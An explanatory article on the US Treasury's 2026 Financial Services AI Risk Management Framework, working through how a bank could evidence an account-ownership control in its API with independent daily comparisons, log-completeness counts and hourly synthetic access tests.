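The US Treasury published the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework on 19 February 2026. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the framework includes a questionnaire that matches the controls to how far a firm has adopted AI, a matrix of 230 control objectives, a guidebook, and a reference guide of more than 400 pages with examples of evidence. The subjects of the objectives include data, testing, monitoring, suppliers and consumer protection.

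The framework is guidance, not a regulation, but Lowenstein Sandler, a firm that advises on such matters, expects examiners to organise their questions around it, as they have with earlier guidance on information security. Even if that prediction is wrong, the questions the firm lists are useful for any audit.

### Evidence for one control

The table applies Lowenstein Sandler's six questions to the ownership check in the accounts API.

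| Examiner's question | The example bank's answer |
|---|---|
| Where is the control? | In the accounts API, on every request for a record |
| Who owns it? | A named manager in the team that runs the API |
| What system enforces it? | The API's own code, using the customer ID in the token and the account ownership records |
| What evidence shows that it works? | A daily comparison of every record returned with the ownership records in force at the time |
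| How does the bank monitor drift? | Tests after every release, and an alert for any mismatch in the daily comparison |
| How does it test dependencies on suppliers? | Direct requests to the API with test tokens, which confirm that the check works without the vendor's model |

Lowenstein Sandler warns that a bank's position is weaker if the answer is in a policy document instead of a system log. A log can also be poor evidence if it contains only a check's own results, because a faulty check could record "allowed" for a request it should have refused.

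The daily comparison avoids this because a separate program, written by another team, recomputes the right answer. The program needs past versions of the ownership records as well as the current one, since a bookkeeper who could read an account in March may have lost that right by June.

Suppose the API returned three million records in one day, and the program found no mismatches. An auditor who instead checked 300 of them at random and found no errors couldn't rule out a failure rate just below 1%, or nearly 30,000 records disclosed to the wrong people.

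The auditor must also confirm that the log is complete, because a missing entry could hide a failure. The network equipment in front of the API can count requests independently, and its count should match the number of log entries.

A clean comparison might also mean that nobody tried to open a stranger's account that day. To address this, the bank can create two invented customers in the live system and have a script log in as one of them every hour to request the other's account. The log should contain 24 of these refusals a day. If one is missing, either the script or the ownership check has stopped working, and staff need to find out which.
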